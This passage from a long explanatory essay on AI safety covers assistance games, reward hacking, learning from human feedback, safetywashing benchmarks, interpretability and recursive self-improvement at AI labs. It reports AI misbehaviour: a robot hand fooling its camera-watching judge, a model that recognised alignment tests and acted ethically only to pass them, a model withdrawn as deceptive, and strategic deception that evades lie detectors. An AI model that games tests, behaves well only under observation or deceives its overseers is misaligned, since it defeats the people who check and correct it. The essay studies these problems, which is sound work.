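The basic game has one human, but a powerful machine would usually affect many people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, pointed out that impossibility theorems from voting theory then apply, and that people may mislead the machine to get their way. Suppose two people share a house, and one wants it at 18 degrees and the other at 22. If the machine sets the average of what they seem to want, each has a reason to exaggerate. Fickinger and his colleagues studied how far people would be deterred from misleading the machine if they had to live with the choices they made while doing so. This would reduce the incentive to lie, but someone would still have to decide how much each person's preferences count. Russell, a co-author of the paper, also asks what a machine should do about people who want others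 to suffer.

Preferences also change over time. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two. A machine might also change what people want, if that is the easiest way to satisfy them. He compares this to propaganda that makes people content with their rulers.

Some critics think a machine should not settle such questions by inference. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that this kind of safety research avoids a difficult discussion of which values are at stake in, say, medicine or policing, by proposing to model whatever values people's behaviour reveals. Gilbert worked at Russell's centre at Berkeley. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, the same researchers and a co-author (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) credited the field with aiming at "provably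 beneficial" rather than merely optimal systems, but complained that its formal work often assumes perfectly rational agents. This second complaint is less fair to Russell, who lists human irrationality among the main open problems.

Even a complete solution would leave two dangers. Russell is not optimistic about stopping a criminal from building a machine without the safeguards. He also fears that people might let good machines run everything and lose the ability to look after themselves, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*.

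### How far this is from language models

Russell wanted researchers to rebuild each branch of AI, from search to planning, without the assumption of a fixed objective. He expected this to get easier because, in 2022, he thought the field would probably return within a decade to systems made of separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability. A designer could look inside such a system and find its beliefs about human preferences. So far he has been wrong, and the most capable systems are still large neural networks.

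Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, but this does not make a model a player in an assistance game. The developer does not specify a set Θ of possible human preferences, and nobody can identify the probabilities the model assigns to them. A language model may ask what its user meant, but no theorem guarantees that it will ask when it should.

Researchers have continued to work on assistance games. Earlier studies used about ten or fewer possible rewards and simple worlds in which the human wanted to collect lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method for an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant who meet repeatedly and both have to learn how to cooperate. This removes a weakness of the original theory,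 which calculated the best pair of strategies as if someone could program the human too. But researchers still have to specify the possible preferences in advance, which is much harder for an assistant that might do almost any kind of work.

### Russell's position in 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an interview with The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports that he called perfect alignment unattainable. He also regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, because people took it to mean a machine that knows exactly what we want.

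Russell had already started from this premise in his three principles, so it does not mean he has given up, though the headline makes it sound that way. He wants machines that remain safe even though they never fully know what people want. He has become more worried about the machines that companies are building in the meantime. *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) reports that he warned in June that humanity was losing control of AI. OpenAI withdrew its model because of test results, not because it had failed to meet a mathematical standard of the kind Russell proposes. No company has yet shown that a leading model meets such a standard.

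### A new goal or the old one

Russell still shares the founders' ambition. He describes general-purpose AI as the field's goal from the beginning, and estimates that using it to give everyone on Earth a comfortable standard of living would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion today. His machines would also need most of the abilities sought in the Dartmouth proposal, because a machine has to understand language and form abstractions to work out what a person wants from what she says and does. If his theory holds, the machine will serve her better as it becomes more intelligent. Work on capability and safety would then be part of the same project, as it was for Yudkowsky in 2001.

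Russell would judge a machine's success by whether it achieves our objectives, rather than its own as in the standard model. He calls this "a change in the definition of AI itself". A machine could meet all four founding goals and still fail his test, because the 1955 proposal does not mention whom the machine should serve. A modest program could pass without meeting any of those goals if its task were simple enough for people to state the objective completely.

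Russell also oversimplifies the history. He writes that AI has followed the standard model since its inception, although he acknowledges that some early researchers were more interested in imitating human thought. The 2015 letter dates the focus on agents that make good decisions to only "the last 20 years or so", which fits the evidence better. The Dartmouth proposal aimed to describe intelligence precisely enough to simulate it, and only Minsky's personal plan was mainly about a machine that seeks goals. So Russell is correcting the goal that his own generation put into its textbooks, and adding a condition that the founders left out of their goals and that Wiener had stated by 1960. Russell's new idea is that people may never be sure they have met this condition, and should build machines that take that uncertainty into account.

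## How safety became a branch of machine learning

The 2015 open letter asked researchers to make AI beneficial as well as capable. Many of the long-term problems in the paper that followed it concerned machines that did not exist, so nobody could run experiments on them. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed problems that researchers could start on at once. It focused on accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of a machine learning system. Three of the six researchers who wrote it worked at Google Brain, a deep learning laboratory, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

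"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) expects AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial. It mentions Bostrom's scenario of a superintelligence with the wrong goal, but argues that discussing accidents doesn't require such extreme cases, which can lead to speculative discussions "that lack precision". It also expects the problems it describes to matter more as AI systems become more capable and control machinery directly instead of only making recommendations. This approach assumes that the dangers of future machines already exist in smaller form in present ones. Yudkowsky's main worry, a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, had no obvious smaller form in 2016, and it is not among the paper's five problems.

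### Five accidents with a cleaning robot

Amodei and his colleagues illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

1. *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers rewarded it for cleaning and forgot about vases.
2. *Reward hacking.* If the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, it can switch off its cameras, cover the mess up, or hide from people who might point out more.
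3. *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray mobile phones. The office workers could tell it whether it has thrown out something they wanted, but they will not answer such questions all day, so it has to learn from a few answers.
4. *Safe exploration.* The robot learns by trying things out. It can safely experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
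5. *Distributional shift.* Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and it may not notice that anything has changed.

With side effects and reward hacking, the designers have given the robot the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, they know what they want, but checking the robot's work often enough is impractical. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective may be right, and the harm comes from how the robot learns or from situations it has not yet seen. Most of these problems were already known. Wiener's bottle factory had the wrong objective, and Turing had noted in 1950 that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys very little information. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" added the demand that each problem lead to an experiment on the learning systems of the day.

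### Making side effects measurable

Designers can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but cannot list everything else it should leave alone. Amodei and his colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing its environment, and found a fault in each version they considered.

The simplest penalty grows with how much the office differs from its state when the robot started. A robot with this penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better version compares the office with how it would be if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The result also depends on how the designers describe the world, since they could describe a spinning fan as always changing or always the same.

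Another idea was to penalise influence, using a standard measure of how many different outcomes an agent can bring about. By this measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes counts for very little, because the agent can only press it or leave it. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash the vase now, to remove the option of smashing it later. Amodei and his colleagues saw a resemblance to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969. The frame problem is that a program that reasons in logic needs some economical way to represent everything an action leaves unchanged.

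*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, turned the problem into a game small enough to run in seconds. The agent moves around a few squares and has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, but a separate performance score, which the agent never sees, deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. An agent with a high reward and a low performance score has done its task but caused damage on the way. Two standard reinforcement learning agents did not solve the games satisfactorily.

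This made safety look like the rest of machine learning, where a researcher can propose a method, report a score and invite others to beat it. The same convenience had drawn people in the 1990s towards small gains in accuracy on standard data sets. The drawback is easy to see in the game, where the researchers had to decide beforehand that moving a box into a corner counts as damage, whereas the original problem was that designers cannot foresee the damage.

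### Learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the six, soon began working on how to make the most of scarce human judgement. With Shane Legg and three others, they published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. They cited the fear of machines with the wrong objectives as one reason for the work. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

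Hardly anyone could write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can recognise one. As *What Is AI Safety?* points out, the same is true of complicated tasks with language, where it is easier to judge an answer than to write a model one. To train a language model in this way, developers take these steps:

1. They give a prompt, x, to a model that has already learned to predict text, and collect two answers, A and B.
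2. A person reads both answers and chooses the better one.
3. After collecting many thousands of choices, they train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score, r. It treats the person's choice as a matter of probability:

   P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

   The developers adjust the reward model until it gives the choices that people really made as high a probability as possible.
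4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. For each answer y, the quantity to maximise on average is

   r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, and β sets the size of a penalty for moving away from the original model.

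Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. It predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. If the person chooses B, the next adjustment lowers A's score and raises B's. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. The reward model therefore learns which answer people liked better, but it cannot learn from a comparison alone whether either answer was acceptable.

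The penalty is there because the reward model only imitates human judgement, and a system that searches hard for high scores will find the places where the imitation is wrong. Researchers at OpenAI showed this in 2020, when they used the method to summarise Reddit posts. As they trained harder against the reward model, people at first liked the summaries more and then less, while the predicted scores kept rising. Reward hacking can also exploit the mistakes of human judges. In an early OpenAI experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to the person watching to be holding it.

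The early results were nonetheless strong. In the 2020 experiment, people preferred summaries by a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those written by humans 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43 per cent of the time. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used feedback from about 40 contractors to train models to follow instructions. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, the new models invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The new models showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

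### A safety method that made a product

A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Training on people's preferences, which began as a way to tell machines what people want, made the model reply, stay on the subject and follow instructions. OpenAI used almost the same procedure for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Customers wanted chatbots that understood what they were asking for, and other companies soon sold ones trained in similar ways.

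Some safety researchers concluded that the method had done harm by speeding up the race towards AGI. Christiano defended it in early 2023, arguing that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems without first trying the basic solutions, and that companies would soon have found some other way to make language models useful. Nobody can test what would have happened without the method. But in the 2022 comparison, raters preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from one over a hundred times larger that lacked this training, so it is hard to believe that the training made little commercial difference.

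The reward model's formula also explains why the two purposes are so hard to separate. It records that a person chose A, but not why. The person may have chosen A because it was less harmful, was better informed, or agreed with them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents the resulting argument against calling such work safety research: people prefer smarter assistants, so a machine that learns to satisfy their preferences learns to be smarter. It also presents arguments on the other side, such as the distinction between what a system can do and how easily people can direct it. Ren and colleagues thought such arguments could continue indefinitely, so they measured the overlap instead.

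### How far safety scores track capability

Ren and his colleagues tested 26 chat models. They gave each model a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

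| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
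| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. MT-Bench, a test of alignment in the everyday sense, was therefore at least as good a guide to general capability as a typical capability test. Its correlation with the computing power developers used for training was similar, at 79.8 per cent. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on such a test, and announce progress on safety. Ren and his colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

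More capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise what is right, but they did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests what a model does when a game rewards ruthlessness. Greater capability may therefore improve a model's moral judgement without improving its conduct. This fits Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, though a few dozen chat models are limited evidence for a claim about all possible minds. Ren and his colleagues warn against relying even on the distinction between judgement and conduct without measuring whether it holds.

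The choice of formula can also decide the result. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. A system that guesses at yes-or-no questions with 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right nine times in ten and always gives its confidence as 90 per cent. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.25 for the first system and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Across the chat models, it had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had one of 20.1 per cent.

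These figures come from comparing finished models, so they do not show that size caused the higher safety scores. The developers who could afford the most computing power could probably also afford more training on human preferences. Ren and his colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is not a sign of quality, since a meaningless test would have one too. Their verdict on oversight is the least convincing. Researchers use QuALITY in experiments where a supervisor who cannot read a long passage tries to learn the truth about it from a system that can. Success depends on how often the supervisor reaches the right answer. The high correlation shows that a model's own score on the questions is a poor measure of safety, but it does not show whether the methods of supervision work.

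### What counts as safety research

Ren and his colleagues want to reserve the name "AI safety" for goals that can be measured separately from general improvements in capability. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition, which covers any work meant to reduce harm. They think most safety researchers would accept this definition, but that many apply a narrower one in practice, treating bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal and future catastrophes as central. They would rather compare every project on its merits, and they want experts on social harms included when politicians seek advice on AI safety.

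The proposals conflict over, for example, a project that makes a medical chatbot more accurate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count it as safety research because it would reduce harm to patients. Ren and his colleagues probably would not, because larger models become more accurate anyway. Their definition is more useful to a donor who wants to fund work that companies would not do for profit, but it is a poor guide for a hospital, which needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong, whatever the reason. Someone who fears human extinction can accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broader definition and still argue that preventing extinction matters most.

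*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers that gave the need for safe AI as a motive and had lessons beyond a single application. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected them from 2,783 candidates, found by searching two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and following citations from 11 influential papers. They sorted the papers by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples or blurred images. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, which includes MIRI's old subjects: agents that resist correction and agents that can rewrite their own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering done for aircraft and medicines, and that presenting it as a project about extinction may drive other researchers away.

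This picture partly reflects Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and much ordinary statistics is about robustness. They acknowledge that they left out most preprints and did not cover the online forums where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work. The review is good evidence that a large body of practical safety work exists, but weak evidence about how the whole field divides its effort. Some of that work would also not count as safety under the narrower definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, which excludes deliberate attacks, one of the four main clusters of terms they found.

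People who study AI's social harms usually call their subject AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often ethics and safety researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They used the keywords to class 2,874 of these as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as about both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. Shuffling the labels at random almost never produced so high a figure, and removing the 200 best-connected authors raised this share to 89.7 per cent. Five per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two sides.

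The two sides are less separate in the individual records than the figure of 83.1 per cent suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 per cent had keywords from both fields in their records. Many people evidently write on both subjects but seldom with a specialist from the other side. Roytburg and Miller trace the separation to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers say that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model.

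Their study does not measure the distance between safety and capability research, which may well be smaller. The researchers who developed learning from human feedback worked at laboratories that were also trying to build AGI, and they used the same tools and sometimes the same models. The two kinds of research differ mainly in what the researchers are trying to establish.

| | Capability research | AI safety research |
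|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Systems that can do more, and do it better | Systems that cause less harm (for some researchers, mainly less catastrophic harm) |
| Measure of success | A higher score on a task, or a product that people choose | Less harmful behaviour than a more capable model would show anyway |
| Kind of evidence | The system does the task, and others can repeat the test | Tests in which the system does no harm, study of its internal workings, and arguments about situations that nobody can safely try |

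Evidence of safety is much harder to get than evidence of capability. A single proof is enough to show that a program can prove a theorem, but 3,000 independent trials without misbehaviour show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a model misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 uses. That could still mean about a million failures in a billion uses. Even this weak conclusion holds only if the model behaves in trials as it does in use.

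### When the model recognises the test

In 2025 that requirement failed in a leading model. Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, explains that this was not good news, because the model had become better at noticing when it was being tested and then chose the most ethical action in order to pass. People could now study a small version of what Yudkowsky had worried about, a machine that behaves well under observation.

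Anthropic's researchers dealt with the model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activity. They took a pair of prompts that differed in how much they resembled a test, recorded the network activity each produced, and calculated the difference. This gave them a "steering vector", a pattern associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted this pattern while the model was working, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. The original result of zero was therefore misleading, but 8 per cent is not a precise measure of the model's true behaviour, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind's team also warns that it is hard to rule out side effects from the intervention.

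The team took this as a model for its own work. Its field, mechanistic interpretability, studies the calculations inside a neural network to work out how the network produces its answers. The original ambition was to reverse-engineer a whole network. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The hope was that each feature would mean something to a person. The team measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The errors got smaller, but nobody knew how small they had to be for a person to understand the network.

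The team learned more when they applied the technique to specific tasks. They had expected a classifier built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not. The features were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes between people it can recall facts about and people it cannot. But they were no better at suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 than the steering vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the team's leader (Nanda, 2025), recommends choosing tasks on present models that stand in for a specific safety goal, and trying the simplest method first.

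These stand-in tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write down that they are about to lie. It would get an excellent score but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team's remedy is to keep asking how the task might differ from the real goal.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. He thought that most safety researchers had given up on understanding intelligence, and that the younger ones might not know what they had given up. He saw the same change in AI as a whole. Its first researchers were trying to understand cognition, but deep learning put "that quest on hold" in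 favour of results that are easier to measure. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that people can greatly reduce the risk from AI without a complete theory.

Ngo's complaint is close to McCarthy's of 1998, but it is about safety research. The team answers part of it well by pointing out that, after years of work on the more ambitious programme, researchers still could not tell how near they were to its goal. The team does not claim that full reverse-engineering is impossible, and calls it one bet among several. But if the small version of a danger differs from the large one in some way that matters, researchers could learn this beforehand only from a better theory, and fewer people are now trying to develop one.

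### An outside check on a safety claim

Companies now publish long arguments that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour would be very unlikely to go unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop harder-to-find kinds of misalignment from causing catastrophic harm. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic had raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

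METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited capability gets weaker each time capability research, including Anthropic's own, succeeds. The review also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the reviewers were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

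The difficulty arises partly because the pieces of evidence are not independent. Anthropic supports its claim about undetected misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned, a review of its training methods, and tests of the finished models. Suppose that two of these checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25, but if they always fail together because the model recognises a test, both will miss it one time in five and the second check adds nothing. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

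For their review, Jurkovic and his colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, although it removed nothing. Some examples in that version, which the public cannot read, led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR got much more access for a November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but this time Anthropic used its right to remove material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers. Outsiders can read METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

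More access would not solve the whole problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are talking about auditing safety claims before agreeing on how to test them. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether its training made it safer or only better at the benchmark.

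## Self-improving AI at companies that also do safety research

Anthropic, whose safety claims METR reviewed, does safety research and also builds some of the most capable models in the world. Google DeepMind and OpenAI do both as well, and all three companies had founders who worried about the AI they were setting out to build.

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, took "solve intelligence" as its slogan. The slogan doesn't mention safety, but Shane Legg, a co-founder, said in a 2011 interview that he ranked AI first among this century's risks. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, now describes its mission as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they wanted to advance digital intelligence "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". OpenAI's 2018 charter added that it would "stop competing with and start assisting"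 a careful rival that came close to building AGI first. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and introduced it as "an AI safety and research company".

### Whether careful people should build it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the six researchers behind "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", explains why he does both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His argument runs roughly as follows:

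1. Many groups are able to build powerful AI, so one company cannot prevent it by staying out.
2. The size of the danger depends on the builders' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.
3. A careful company can publish its safety methods and show that responsible practices are possible. Rivals will copy them to attract staff and customers.
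4. The total risk is therefore lower than it would be if that company did not exist.

Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". As evidence for the third step, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. That is plausible, but Amodei has a stake in the claim, and a rival may be interested in a practice without adopting it.

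Another reason for safety researchers to work where the strongest models are is that some dangers appear only in capable systems. Nobody could study how models recognise tests until models began to do so, and Anthropic's researchers could suppress that ability only because they could alter the network's internal activity. But this is a reason to have access to the strongest models, which people can have without building them. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks this autumn, and Amodei wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.

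The main objection is that a careful company speeds up the race. Amodei accepts this, writing that his strategy works best for the company in the lead but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The fourth step holds only if the good example removes more risk than the extra speed adds, and nobody can check this by observing a world without Anthropic. The history gives the critics some support, because people who feared a race have twice added a competitor to it. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they did not want Google to develop AGI alone, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety.

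On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's main charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and are unlikely to have shared all the safety researchers' reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence for the charge.

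Amodei's essay appeared twelve days later and gives the company's side. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, that it has surely made many mistakes, and that it would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely. The critics' point about February is the hardest for him to answer. A careful company differs from a careless one mainly in what it does when caution would hurt its business, and outsiders who once had an advance commitment from Anthropic now have to rely on its judgement at the time.

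### What self-improvement now means

Self-improvement was the fifth problem on the Dartmouth list, and the founders pictured a machine working on itself. Today, a finished language model writes code and helps plan and run experiments, and the company uses the results to train a successor; the model does not redesign its own network. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI) because each improved model helps produce the next, as in Good's 1965 argument. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the idea, asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) what the "self" is. At present, the best answer is probably the whole company, including its staff, computers and models.

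Amodei treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and that any company would be unwise to allow it.

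In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok, printed in *Import AI 477* (2026), Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, told economists and bankers that the singularity had begun and that AI was "contributing to its own development". As evidence from inside Anthropic, he said its researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

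### How much faster research has become

Google DeepMind gave a much calmer assessment the same month. The safety report for its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development and that people remained involved, although AI was taking over some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

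In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next versions of Gemini.

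The two accounts are compatible. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without help from AI, so AI could be contributing a lot even if the rate of progress is steady. The company's practice may also have changed between the two dates. Still, the October finding is based on a measured index, while an executive talking about his own products has a reason to make the technology sound impressive. His remark justifies measuring again, but not yet discarding the October finding.

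METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November. It used a version of a public index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared the growth of Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with growth over the preceding year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was.

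METR also tentatively guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means 0.72 of the extra 0.9 came from AI, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and other kinds of research may have sped up less. Readers also have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's cuts.

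In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that, on a naive extrapolation from these results, full self-improvement may be less than a year away. He allowed that the estimates might be wrong or that bottlenecks might appear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

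### Choosing the next experiment

Research involves deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, as well as writing code. People in the field call skill at these decisions "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this skill using eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI companies work on, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes an experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every trial, writes the code, runs it on a single powerful chip and reports the results. The first model keeps proposing experiments until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed.

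Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same assistant. They mainly measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. They compared the model's average performance with the best human attempt at each problem, which if anything favoured the people. But with only eight problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight.

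Between 2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months, and since then it has doubled about every three months. But the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have rapidly become quicker at matching an expert's results, while the best results they can reach have kept improving at the same rate as before.

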